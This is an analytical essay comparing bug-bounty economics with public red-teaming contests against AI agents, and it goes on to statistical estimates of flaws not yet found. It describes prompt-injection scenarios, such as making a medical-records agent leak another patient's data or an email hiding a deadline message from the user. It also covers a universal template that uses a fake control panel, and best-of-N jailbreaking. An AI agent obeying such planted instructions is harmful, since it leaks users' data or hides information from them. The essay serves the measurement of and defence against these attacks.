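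Sridhar and Ng found no significant effect of new programmes. They argue that the earlier regression may have confused cause and effect, since organisations might join HackerOne because existing programmes are receiving plenty of reports. This is a fair criticism of the method, but it doesn't explain the earlier result. If organisations joined when reports were high, launches would coincide with more reports, which would hide any loss of hunters. Sridhar and Ng's own estimates were also negative, though too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Their sample included only programmes that had started out private, open only to invited hunters. They note that private programmes have a more stable group of hunters, so new launches may affect these programmes less.

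*Diversity or Concentration*, a poster based on HackerOne data, found that whether hunters spread their time across many bounty programs or concentrate on a few depends partly on their reputation.

### Fewer vulnerabilities or fewer hunters?

Changing the pay while leaving the software much as it was can separate these explanations. Google nearly did this in July 2024, when it raised its main bug bounty's rewards, which had barely changed since 2013. The maximum for the most sensitive services went from $31,337 to $101,010. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked for Google, used the company's internal records to compare the 18 months before the change with the six months from July.

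The average payment per vulnerability rose by 177%, from about $1,500 to $4,200. The number of distinct vulnerabilities reported rose by 37%, from about 35 a month to 48. In two other Google programmes that did not change their reward tables, the number rose by 11%. Wang and colleagues knew of no major change to the software during 2024. If the pay rise caused the increase, many of the extra vulnerabilities had probably existed before it, but hunters had not thought them worth the effort.

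Economists measure this kind of response as an elasticity, the percentage change in finds divided by the percentage change in pay. Google's overall figure was 0.21, which means doubling the pay would bring in about 20% more vulnerabilities. Sridhar and Ng estimated a similar 0.1 to 0.2 for HackerOne. Wang and colleagues suggest that many hunters come across vulnerabilities while using a product for other reasons. A higher reward may encourage them to report what they find, but it won't make them find more. Professional hunters, who can choose where to spend their time, respond more strongly to pay.

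The response was much larger for the most valuable finds. According to the published figures, reports in the top tier, which covers the most sensitive services, went from roughly one every three months to more than three a month. Their elasticity was 7.24, though with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.2 to 32. Google redrew its reward categories at the same time, so part of the increase could come from relabelling. Reports that reviewers marked as exceptionally good, a rating that does not depend on those categories, rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month.

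Much of the increase in valuable finds came from hunters who already knew the programme. The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, but a small group of them were far more productive than earlier newcomers. None of this group had moved from another Google programme. They may have come from other companies' bounties, in which case those companies lost some of the work that Google gained. Wang and colleagues know of no study of how readily hunters move between companies.

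The evidence that pay caused the rise is stronger for top-tier vulnerabilities than for the total. Wang and colleagues tested for a jump in July 2024 and found a statistically significant one in the top tier but not in the total. When they excluded Google's cloud products, which got a separate bounty programme that October, the overall increase disappeared but the increase in valuable finds remained.

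There are also signs that some vulnerabilities became scarcer. Top-tier and exceptionally good reports tapered off in late 2025, although total finds were still growing. Wang and colleagues suggest that valuable vulnerabilities may have become harder to find after hunters reported so many in late 2024. But by then other companies had raised their rewards and hunters had started using AI tools, so the cause is uncertain. The decline Sridhar and Ng found is also hard to attribute entirely to pay or competition, because their regression controlled for bounty size and the number of new programmes, though not for how many people were still searching.

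No study has measured what share of the decline comes from hunters leaving. Google's experience suggests that the share can be large, especially for vulnerabilities that take a lot of skill and time to find. Few reports may therefore mean that the software is secure, or that the programme pays too little to attract good hunters. Raising the reward for a few months, or inviting hunters who have never looked at the product, would help a company find out which.

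### What the finds cost

Paying for finds can be much cheaper than employing people to look for them. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of bounties for the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Google paid about $580,000 in 501 bounties for Chrome, or roughly $1,160 each. Mozilla paid about $570,000 in 190 bounties for Firefox, or roughly $3,000 each. The programmes supplied 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's.

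SecurityWeek reports that the bounties cost $485 a day for Chrome and $658 for Firefox, compared with about $500 for one salaried developer working on browser security. Google was buying 167 vulnerabilities a year for about the price of one employee, who would be very unlikely to find that many. But most of the vulnerabilities fixed in both browsers came from other sources, so the comparison shows that a bounty is a cheap addition to a security team, not that it could replace one.

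The low price depends on many people searching for little or no money. Most recipients in both programmes had received only one reward, and Finifter and colleagues found that bounty hunting did not typically pay as well as a full-time job. A hunter who finds nothing in a week earns nothing, while a salaried tester would still be paid. This saves the company money but gives hunters a reason to leave as soon as finds become rare.

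The cost per find also tends to rise as a programme ages. Maillart and colleagues found that a programme's total payments grew as the number of vulnerabilities found by all participants, raised to the power 1.27. At that rate, the hundredth vulnerability costs about three and a half times as much as the first. The researchers question whether companies can sustain this in the long run.

Rewards are only part of what a bug bounty costs. Sridhar and Ng cite a study that put the average cost of a programme at $85,000 a year, less than the cost of two software engineers in the UK. They note that this figure excludes platform subscriptions, programme management and the staff time spent sifting through reports. Sifting has since taken more time, as Wang and colleagues describe an influx of worthless AI-written reports in 2025 that sometimes pushed reviewers' workload to a critical level.

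Mozilla has responded by asking hunters to do more of the checking. Under its *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026), a report can earn a reward only if it includes a simple test case that reproduces the problem. This should reduce the time staff spend on theoretical concerns, though it may also put off people who notice a real vulnerability but lack the time or skill to demonstrate it. The number of rewarded finds could then fall even if the browser is no more secure, so anyone who uses bounty records to draw a discovery curve needs to know when the rules changed.

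### What it is worth to fix a vulnerability

The price of a find says little about how much harm the fix prevents. If nobody else would ever have found the vulnerability, fixing it prevents no attacks. If the company's own engineers would have found it the next day, the bounty buys one day of extra safety. A fix is worth most when an attacker would otherwise have found the vulnerability before the defenders did. As a rough formula,

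value of the fix = chance that an attacker would have found it first × harm from the attack.

Suppose one vulnerability could cause $1 million of damage and has a 1% chance of being found first by an attacker, while another could cause $100,000 of damage and has a 20% chance. Fixing the first prevents $10,000 of expected damage and fixing the second prevents $20,000, but most reward tables would pay more for the first.

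Nobody can observe that chance directly, but rediscovery gives a clue. A vulnerability that several people report independently is probably fairly easy to find, and an attacker could well find it next. *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (Schneier 2017, with Herr and Morris) analyzes more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in various kinds of software. Between 15% and 20% of them were discovered independently at least twice within a year, compared with earlier estimates of 1% to 9%. Within 60 days, the figure was 12.6% for Chrome and 13.9% for Android, and Android's rose to more than 21% within 120 days.

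These figures can be used in Rescorla's test of whether reporting a vulnerability reduces harm. If the chance of rediscovery is 20%, reporting reduces harm only when secret attacks followed by public ones would do at least five times as much harm as public attacks alone. At 15%, they would have to do nearly seven times as much. These thresholds seem to support Rescorla's doubts about looking for vulnerabilities, but the figures cover only one year, and an unreported vulnerability can remain in use for much longer. If the chance stayed at 20% every year, it would reach 67% after five years, and the threshold would fall to about one and a half times.

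But a constant 20% a year is probably too high. An earlier draft of the analysis, *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), reports that more than 60% of all rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within the first month. Some vulnerabilities may be easy enough for several people to find at once, while the rest stay hidden for a long time. Fixes may also contribute, because hunters can't find a vulnerability in the current version once the company has removed it.

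The records also omit what criminals find, because criminals don't report it, so the true rate of rediscovery is higher than the recorded one. But the recorded finders are mostly people trying to help, and a vulnerability that many defenders find quickly may never reach an attacker.

When a code change introduces an obvious problem in Firefox's development builds, several of Mozilla's own systems, including fuzzers and crash reports, often catch it, and outside hunters sometimes do too, according to Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates* (2020). Rediscovery is very common in these cases, but the outside report adds little because Mozilla would soon have fixed the problem anyway. Mozilla therefore introduced a four-day grace period, starting when the faulty code enters the main repository, so that it would not pay hunters for problems its own staff and tools catch in that time. It still wanted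 hunters to examine development builds, because vulnerabilities found there can be fixed before they reach most users.

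## Do finds slow down when people keep attacking the same AI model?

Public attack contests offer better evidence on this question than software records do, because the organisers log every attempt, including the failures. In a contest whose results came out in March 2026, attackers succeeded about as often after thousands of attempts on a model as they had at the start. In OpenBSD and in bug bounties, by contrast, finds declined slowly. However, the same contest attackers might have shown a decline too if the organisers had counted distinct flaws rather than successful attacks, or if anyone had repaired the models during the contest.

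### Two public contests

Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing for AI, hosted two large contests on its website. One, the agent challenge, ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes its 44 scenarios. Each gave an AI agent a job, some simulated tools and rules to follow. In one, the agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and contestants had to make it reveal another patient's data. They could write to the agent directly or hide instructions in material it would read. New scenarios arrived every week for four weeks, and the site hid the models' names.

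The contestants broke every model repeatedly, and at least once in every scenario. Indirect prompt injections had an average success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct messages. Both rates are higher than the 3.4% implied by the contest's totals, probably because Zou and colleagues calculated them per user session, and a session can contain many attempts.

After the challenge, the researchers selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, some of which had not taken part. A single attack per scenario succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. Most models failed in nearly all scenarios within 10 to 100 attacks. These figures apply to an attacker who already has a collection of attacks that worked on some model. Someone starting from nothing would probably need more tries.

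*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the second contest, which dealt only with indirect prompt injection. Each attacker controlled one piece of text, such as an email or a code comment, and had to make the agent do something harmful without giving the user any sign of it. In one scenario, a marketing email had to make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary.

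| | Agent challenge | Prompt injection contest |
|---|---|---|
| Results published | 2025 | 2026 |
| Participants | nearly 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41, including 4 in a pilot |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes as a share of attempts | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Range across models | 1.47% to 6.49% | 0.5% to 8.5% |

The range for the agent challenge comes from Gray Swan's own write-up. In the prompt injection contest, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest.

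Contestants in the prompt injection contest had advantages that criminals usually lack. They could read the conversation up to the point of attack, and they knew exactly which action to trigger. The organisers asked companies to switch off extra filters, so the contestants were attacking models rather than complete products. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the success rates as an upper bound for attacks that have one turn to succeed.

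### A nearly straight line

Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks on each model in the prompt injection contest accumulated at a roughly steady rate as attempts increased. On average, a thousand attempts yielded about 85 successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 5 against Claude Opus 4.5. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), a Gray Swan blog post, reported "no sign of a plateau" and said that more effort always produced more successes. Gray Swan sells protection against these attacks, but the published counts support that description.

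Most of the bends in the lines were upward. The lines for Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models became steeper somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because contestants had found an effective strategy and begun to reuse it. Sharp bends for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 coincided with the discovery of templates that worked on many models. One model's line went flat because contestants temporarily lost access to the model.

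The most widely reusable template accounted for 63 successful attacks with nearly the same wording, across 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. It is a universal attack, the prompt injection counterpart of a universal jailbreak. The template presents the agent with a fictional simulation and a fake control panel, which leads it to treat the planted text as commands from the system.

For the strongest models, a roughly straight line is weak evidence that the rate held steady. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 0.5% of 12,000 attempts, or only about 60 times. If 35 of those failures had come in the first half of the attempts and 25 in the second, the attackers' success rate would have dropped by almost a third, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance.

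### Which attacks work on other models

Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks, at most nine from each original pairing of model and scenario, on all 13 models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on 44% to 81% of tries against the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on 12% to 69% of tries against the other models.

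Attacks on weak models seldom worked on strong ones. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, and only 1% succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same attacks worked 25% to 64% of the time on other weak models.

The agent challenge had shown a similar pattern, and the same attacks tended to work on models from the same developer. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou put the share of attacks that transfer between models at 15% to 50%.

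One explanation is that strong and weak models share a weakness. CAISI, the US government centre that helped analyse the contest, writes in its post *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that universal attacks may exploit a common weakness in how models follow instructions. An attack that gets past heavy safety training would then work on almost any model, while a cruder attack would work only on models with light safety training.

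Contestants could see an attack succeed on one model and adapt it for a harder one, which may also explain part of the pattern. An attack that finally beat Claude Opus 4.5 may already have beaten several other models. The sample of 44 attacks is also small, particularly if some are variations on one idea.

The 13 straight lines are not independent evidence, because a contestant who finds a template that works on nine models can raise several lines at once.

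### Counting successes on a target that nobody repairs

Suppose the shop never fixes its faulty search box. The same odd punctuation works every time, so an attacker who tries it a thousand times succeeds a thousand times. A plot of successes against attempts would be a straight line, even though the shop has only one vulnerability.

An invented example shows how much the rate of finds depends on repair. A model has 20 flaws, and every attempt has a 0.2% chance of hitting each one, or 4% in total. The company leaves one copy of the model unchanged and repairs the other after every successful attempt. Each repair completely removes the flaw that was hit, without creating another.

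| Attempts | Successes, no repairs | Successes, each flaw repaired when found |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 10 | 8 |
| 500 | 20 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 17 |
| 2,000 | 80 | 20 |
| 4,000 | 160 | 20 |

Both copies start with the same 20 flaws and face the same attackers. The total number of successful attacks keeps rising in a straight line if nobody repairs the flaws, but with repairs the success rate follows the exponential decay that reliability engineers use for software. The right-hand column also gives the number of distinct flaws found in the unrepaired copy, because repeat successes with the same flaw don't add to that number. A straight line of successes could therefore come from one flaw, 20 flaws or an endless supply.

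Real repairs to AI systems, such as Anthropic's filter for Fable 5, are often less complete than the ones in this example. If repairs stop only some versions of an attack, successful attacks on the repaired copy fall more slowly.

This also means the contest's unrepaired copy can resemble a deployed agent. If nobody knows how to patch a type of flaw, a deployed agent may remain exposed to it for months, and attackers can keep using whatever works. The straight line is a reasonable guide to that danger. At a success rate of 0.5%, an attacker who sends 1,000 different injections can expect about five to succeed. A company deciding whether more testing will reveal anything new needs to count only the flaws it had not already heard of.

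### What counted as a new success

Those two counts differed widely in the contest data. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed about 1,700 times in the 37 main scenarios, an average of about 45 per scenario. Contestants broke it in all 37, so the count of broken scenarios would have stopped rising at 37 while the count of successful attacks kept growing. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of the 37, with an average of four or five successful attacks in each.

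Counting broken scenarios underestimates the number of flaws, because two attacks can break the same scenario through different flaws. Counting successful attacks overestimates it, because Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicates only when the text, model and scenario were all identical. An attack with one word changed counted as new, which is how one template could supply 63 successes.

Chance added more repeats, because models do not always respond the same way to the same text and the organisers tried each attack only once per model. When they later reran successful attacks on the models they had originally beaten, many failed, although at least half succeeded again on the Claude and GPT models. Someone with an attack that works half the time can make small changes to the wording and add a success on about every second attempt.

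The researchers used AI models and a manual check to sort the attempts into 27 broad strategies, such as impersonating someone in authority or faking an error message. The true number of flaws presumably lies between 27 and 8,648, a range too wide to be very helpful. The strategies resemble the classes of weakness that Sinha and colleagues want testers to record, and the individual attacks resemble the entries under each class.

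The agent challenge raises the same difficulty. One template, with a slot for the harmful task, worked in 58% of the scenarios tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% of those tested on Llama 3.3 70B. A software researcher who traced that many failures to one coding mistake would probably report a single vulnerability.

### New scenarios and a few busy people

The organisers of the prompt injection contest released the 37 main scenarios in two waves. Each wave gave attackers untested scenarios, much as a software release gives bug hunters new code. Contestants who had run out of ideas for the old scenarios could start on the new ones, which would keep the overall success rate up even if new ways to break each scenario became harder to find.

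Learning also pushes the rate up. OpenAI's o3 joined the agent challenge late, after contestants had practised for weeks and built up a stock of working attacks. Zou and colleagues warn that this late entry may have inflated the success rate of attacks on o3. Contestants who moved from easy targets to hard ones would have pulled the rate down. These effects may have partly cancelled out in the prompt injection contest. If so, its nearly constant rate does not mean that any one task stayed equally difficult.

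The result also depends on a small number of people. In the prompt injection contest, about 50 contestants, roughly a ninth of the field, made 88% of the attempts, averaging about 4,800 each compared with 80 for each other contestant. The top 50 had a similar share of the successes, so they seem to have been more persistent rather than much more successful per attempt, although the people who made the most attempts may not be the same ones who had the most successes. Four of the five universal attack groups the researchers identified each came entirely from a different person. In the agent challenge, Gray Swan credits one of the joint leaders with 924 unique successes, about 30 times the average.

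Bug bounty hunters tend to run out of ideas, but the main part of the prompt injection contest lasted two weeks, which may have been too short for that to happen to its busiest contestants. They also had little reason to stop reusing a good template, since a small change could produce another success. Nobody can tell from the total how many of the 50 still had new ideas at the end.

Uneven interest in the models is a less serious problem, because most models had between 130 and 160 attackers and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between the number of attackers and the success rate. The ranking of models is therefore more trustworthy than any conclusion about how many flaws remain to be found.

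### Curves that flatten without repairs

A measure that ignores repeated successes gives a different picture. *Helpful to a Fault*, a 2026 paper on agents that assist with harmful requests, defines S as the number of strategies a tester tries on one harmful request up to and including the first that works. Its discovery function is

Dis(s) = Pr(S ≤ s),

the probability that one of the first s strategies works. Each request can count only once, so reusing a successful attack doesn't raise the curve. The area under the curve, up to a fixed limit on strategies, is larger when testers break through earlier. Testers can use it to compare two models that end up with the same proportion of broken requests but take different amounts of work.

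Published results for Claude Opus 4.5 follow this kind of curve. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives an attacker's chance of success within 1, 10 and 100 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark. The middle column below shows what those chances would be if every attempt in every scenario had the same 4.7% chance of success.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success if all scenarios were equally hard | Reported chance |
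|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The reported chance is well below 99% because some scenarios are much harder than others. Attackers succeed at the easy ones in the first few attempts, which leaves the harder ones for later attempts, so finds can slow down even if nobody repairs the model.

An even clearer example comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report released with the model in July 2026. It includes tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns to improve its attacks. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against the older Claude Opus 4.8 with its reasoning mode on, 7.03% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, Shade would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios, but it did so in only 23.

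So the total number of successes can keep rising steadily while new kinds of success become rare. But the benchmark is a fixed collection of attacks and contains no new ideas, and Shade, an automated attacker, may keep returning to methods that worked in training. A flattening curve for either one shows only that this attacker is running out of easy scenarios. A person without these limits might try a different approach and break the remaining 17 scenarios in an afternoon, much as a new tool found old vulnerabilities in Firefox that fuzzers had missed.

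### The later rounds of 2026

Gray Swan planned to repeat the prompt injection contest every quarter, with new scenarios and models. By July, Anthropic was testing its models with attacks from a round that had 28 new scenarios. Anthropic had dropped the benchmark based on the 2025 agent challenge because Claude models resisted nearly all of its attacks. The newer benchmark contained 1,130 attacks, selected because they worked on several models. An attacker had a 2.0% chance of beating Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts.

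A later Anthropic card, published with Claude Fable 5.1, reports results on an enlarged benchmark with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. On this benchmark, the chance of beating Opus 5 within 15 attempts was 4.8%. This is close to the evidence we want, because it tracks the same model as attackers develop new methods. The result suggests that people found effective attacks the earlier round had missed, but the new scenarios may have been easier to attack.

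Anthropic had also changed the test. The later results include cases where a safety classifier hands the task to the older Opus 4.8. This probably made little difference on the contest benchmark, because the two Fable models for which Anthropic gives a breakdown did no worse when the older model took over. It may have mattered more in the Shade coding tests, where Opus 5's failure rate rose from 0.56% of attempts to 2.68% in a few months. Claude Sonnet 5's rate was about 0.3% both times, which suggests that Anthropic changed how it tested Opus 5, not that the attacker got stronger. Comparing the two cards directly would therefore probably overstate how much easier Opus 5 became to attack.

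The contest benchmark is biased against models that contestants attacked directly. These models tend to do worse on the resulting collection of attacks because people tailored the attacks to them. Anthropic now leaves them out of its comparisons. This is sensible for ranking models, but it excludes the ones that people have attacked for longest, which are the most useful for studying whether finds slow down.

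Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes a later contest with a better counting rule. In this one-week live bug bounty, each person could submit only one success per scenario per model, so nobody could build up a total by rewording one attack against the same target. Different people could still submit the same idea. Success rates ranged from 0.19% for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to 14.29% for the weakest model. Anthropic published only an overall rate for each model, so readers cannot tell whether successes became rarer during the week.

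### Data for a fair comparison

To compare AI with software, researchers need an AI system that gets repaired after each find and an identical one that doesn't. Without the second, they could not separate the effect of the repairs from the effect of attackers running out of ideas. A contest could provide both. Organisers would randomly assign contestants to one of two copies of a model and use the same fixed set of scenarios for each. The company would leave one copy unchanged and, every week, retrain the other or update its filters to stop the attacks found so far.

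The organisers would have to decide in advance what counts as a distinct flaw. A rule close to software practice would count two attacks as one flaw if a single repair stops both. But a filter that blocks half of all normal requests could also stop a hundred unrelated attacks, which the rule would then count as one flaw. The organisers would therefore need to test each repair on harmless tasks and reject any that made the agent much less useful. They would also rerun old attacks after every repair to see whether earlier flaws had returned.

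For every attempt, the log should include the contestant, the scenario, the model version, the time spent preparing the attack and the results of several reruns. Preparation time matters because pasting in ten rewordings takes less work than thinking of ten new methods. Researchers could then track each contestant's rate of new finds and check whether some have stopped finding flaws even though the total rate is steady. Adding new contestants partway through would show whether they find flaws that the first group missed.

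There are three results worth looking for:

- If new flaws become rarer on both copies, attackers are running out of ideas whether or not anyone makes repairs.
- If they become rarer only on the repaired copy, the repairs are probably stopping related attacks that nobody has tried yet.
- If they keep arriving at the same rate on both, the supply is too large for this amount of testing to reduce noticeably.

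The contest would have to run for longer than two weeks. It might not need the six years it took to detect a decline in finds in OpenBSD, because attackers can make hundreds of thousands of attempts on AI models in a few weeks.

Software companies could supply the other half of the comparison. Their bug bounty staff see duplicate reports of vulnerabilities that haven't been fixed yet, but studies usually count each vulnerability once. Data that included the duplicates and the hours hunters spent would be more comparable to the count of successes in an AI contest.

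The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI could do some of this work without a new contest, because they have the full data from the prompt injection contest, including the failed attempts. For each model, they could plot how many attempts had been made when each of the 27 strategies first succeeded and when each scenario was first broken. Those graphs would show whether contestants were still finding new ways to break each model when the contest ended, or mostly reusing old ones.

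## How can testers estimate what they have not yet found?

Testers can use how often they have seen each known kind of flaw to estimate how many kinds they have missed. If nearly all the known kinds have turned up many times, there are probably few others, but if many have turned up only once, there are probably more that nobody has seen. The estimate depends heavily on what testers count as one kind.

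### When are two successful attacks the same flaw?

In this invented example, testers make five successful attacks on an agent that manages a company's email and calendar.

| Attack | Technique | Harmful result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Fake notice from the IT department | Leaks private mail |
| B | Same notice as A, with one word changed | Leaks private mail |
| C | Fake notice from the IT department | Deletes a meeting |
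| D | Fake error message | Leaks private mail |
| E | Fake error message | Deletes a meeting |

Grouping by wording gives five flaws, because even A and B differ by a word. Grouping by technique gives two, the fake notice (A, B and C) and the fake error message (D and E). Grouping by harmful result gives a different two, leaked mail (A, B and D) and a deleted meeting (C and E).

If testers group attacks by the repair that stops them, the number of flaws depends on which repair the company chooses. The company could make the agent ask the user before it sends mail to outsiders, which would stop A, B and D, and add a similar rule for deleting meetings, which would stop C and E. The five attacks would then count as two flaws. But if a single filter recognised both kinds of planted text, it would stop all five attacks, and they would count as one flaw.

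Counting by wording needs no judgement, but rewording inflates the total, as it did in the prompt injection contest. Counting by harmful result helps a company see what it could lose, but like the contest's count of broken scenarios, the total can't exceed the number of items on a fixed list. Testers can count by repair only after the repairs exist.

The estimates below group attacks by technique, because that is the best basis for estimating what attackers have yet to think of. Grouping them requires judgement. Researchers sorted the prompt injection contest's attacks into 27 strategies, but could reasonably have drawn the lines elsewhere. Testers should fix their categories before they see the results, because splitting one technique seen twice into two techniques seen once each would raise the estimates even if nobody had found anything new.

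Software can do some of the sorting. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) examines ways to group a language model's answers by meaning, and notes that a small sample tends to contain fewer groups than exist. A count of techniques from a small sample tends to be too low for the same reason, and formulas can partly correct it.

### Estimating from the rare finds

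Ecologists who catalogue insects in a rain forest catch a sample, sort it into species and estimate how many species they missed. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied their methods to software testing. Each input a fuzzer sends to a program corresponds to one insect. Its species is whatever the tester wants to count, such as the path it takes through the code or the error it triggers. Böhme's main hypothesis is that the rare species already found contain almost all the information about the undiscovered ones.

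Suppose testers have 500 successful attacks on an AI model, which fall into 60 techniques. They have seen 24 of the techniques once and 12 twice. The Good-Turing estimator gives the chance that the next successful attack will use a new technique:

f₁ / n = 24 / 500 = 4.8%,

where f₁ is the number of techniques seen exactly once and n is the number of successful attacks.

Alan Turing developed this estimator while working to break the Enigma code in the Second World War, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple justification for it, but Good forgot the details. One way to see why it works is to set aside one of the 500 attacks at random and pretend it hasn't happened yet. It would look new only if none of the other 499 attacks used its technique, which is true of 24 of the attacks.

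At a rate of 4.8%, testers can expect about one new technique per 21 successes. If 3.2% of attempts succeed, as in the prompt injection contest, that is one new technique in about 650 attempts.

The Chao1 formula estimates the total number of techniques. With S for the number seen so far and f₂ for the number seen twice, it gives

S + f₁² / (2f₂) = 60 + 24² / (2 × 12) = 84.

So testers have probably missed at least 24 techniques. The figure is a minimum because there could be any number of others so rare that a sample of 500 gives no hint of them.

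Böhme gives a formula for estimating how many new techniques further testing would find. In this example, another 500 successes should reveal about 15 of the missing techniques, and the chance that the next success uses a new technique would then fall to about 1.8%. Ecologists usually advise against extrapolating beyond twice the original sample, so testers should not use the formula to predict what 5,000 more successes would reveal.

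Böhme tried these methods on a week-long run of a fuzzer against libjpeg-turbo, a widely used library for reading images. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths through the code. It had taken 447 of them only once in 63.6 million inputs, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the chance was below 1 in a million. A tester who relied on the time since the last new path would have thought the chance had risen, because that time was 18 minutes at the 12-hour mark and 31 seconds at the 24-hour mark.

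The fuzzer never crashed the program, but a crash would have counted as a new find. The chance of a new find is therefore an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a crash, so software testers can estimate the remaining risk even when they have found no errors.

The estimated total was less reliable. At 24 hours, the Chao1 estimate implied that the fuzzer had found about 98% of the roughly 5,200 paths it could ever reach. By the end of the week, the fuzzer had found 5,392.

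Chance also affects the estimates. Another 500 successes by the same attackers could easily include 14 or 34 techniques seen once instead of 24, which would change the Good-Turing figure to 2.8% or 6.8%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a much looser bound that holds for every possible mix of techniques. By that bound, an estimate from 500 successes will be within 23 percentage points of the truth at least 95% of the time. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 64,000 successes.

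*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) treats the Good-Turing figure as a cautious estimate, because some of the kinds seen only once may be common. But under the same theory, the average overstatement is at most 1/n, or 0.2 percentage points in this example, so the safety margin is very small.

### Attackers who learn

All these formulas assume that each success is an independent draw from an unchanging mix of techniques, but attackers don't behave that way. Suppose everyone who found one of the 24 rare techniques submits the same attack again with one word changed. Testers have now seen all 24 techniques twice, so f₁ drops to zero, and both formulas imply that nothing is left to find, even though nobody has learned anything new about the model.

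Testers can avoid this problem by counting people instead of attacks. A technique then counts as rare if only one person used it, no matter how many times. If 100 people took part and 24 techniques had only one user each, the next person should bring 0.24 new techniques on average, or about one for every four newcomers. The estimate is valid only if the newcomers resemble the earlier participants.

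Attackers also get better with practice. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) examines fuzzers that use the results of earlier inputs to choose later ones. The chance that such a fuzzer finds a particular error rises as it learns, and the standard estimators substantially underestimated the remaining risk. If an engineer stopped testing when the estimate reached an acceptable level, the true risk might have reached that level only after orders of magnitude more testing. The 2018 study had found that the estimators worked reasonably well for a fuzzer of this type. People who attack AI models also learn from each attempt, so risk estimates based on their successes are probably too low as well.

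One proposed solution is to wait until learning no longer gives the fuzzer much advantage. Some researchers think this happens when the number of items seen once has fallen to the number seen twice. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test this rule, partly on artificial programs whose true totals are known. By that standard, the 500 successes in the example are not enough, because 24 techniques appeared once and only 12 twice.

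Finds that come in groups cause the opposite error. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the 100th input reaches a long stretch of code for the first time. The number of code elements seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, so Good-Turing predicts about ten new elements from every further input. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that contain at least one element seen only once. In their experiments, testers who relied on Good-Turing would have wasted about seven times as much time before stopping as testers who used this count.

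A single jailbreak can also combine several techniques. If eight of the 24 rare techniques came from one attack, only 17 attacks would contain a rare technique, and the estimate would fall from 4.8% to 3.4%.

An estimate also applies only to the kind of search that produced it. Böhme points out that statistical claims about a fuzzer cover only the inputs it can generate. A low estimate from fuzzing would therefore not have ruled out the old vulnerabilities that AI later found in Firefox.

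### How many tries does it take?

An attacker can often get a particular answer from a model without a new technique, by repeating the request with small random changes until one version works. Researchers call this best-of-N jailbreaking, where N is the number of tries.

Requests vary in difficulty, as the contest scenarios did. Let θ be the chance that one try at a given request succeeds. Researchers often describe how θ varies across requests with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and an average of a / (a + b). When a is well below 1, many requests have a θ very close to zero and a few are much easier. For large N, the share of requests still unbroken after N tries is roughly

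C × N^(−a),

where C is a constant that depends on a and b. The table uses a = 0.2 and b = 20, and compares the result with a model that has the same average but is equally hard to break on every request.

| Tries per request | Requests broken, Beta(0.2, 20) | Requests broken if all are equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 8% | 10% |
| 100 | 30% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 55% | over 99.9% |
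| 10,000 | 71% | almost 100% |

The two models would look equally safe in a test with one try per request. With the Beta distribution, each tenfold increase in tries beyond the first 100 breaks only about 37% of the requests that have not yet been broken. But the success rate rises from 1% to 55% in 1,000 tries, which a computer can make quickly.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used this law to predict the result of 1,000 tries from only 100. Their method, SABER, estimates a from the number of successes on each request, then extends the curve from the last observed point:

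unbroken after N tries = unbroken after n tries × (n / N)^a.

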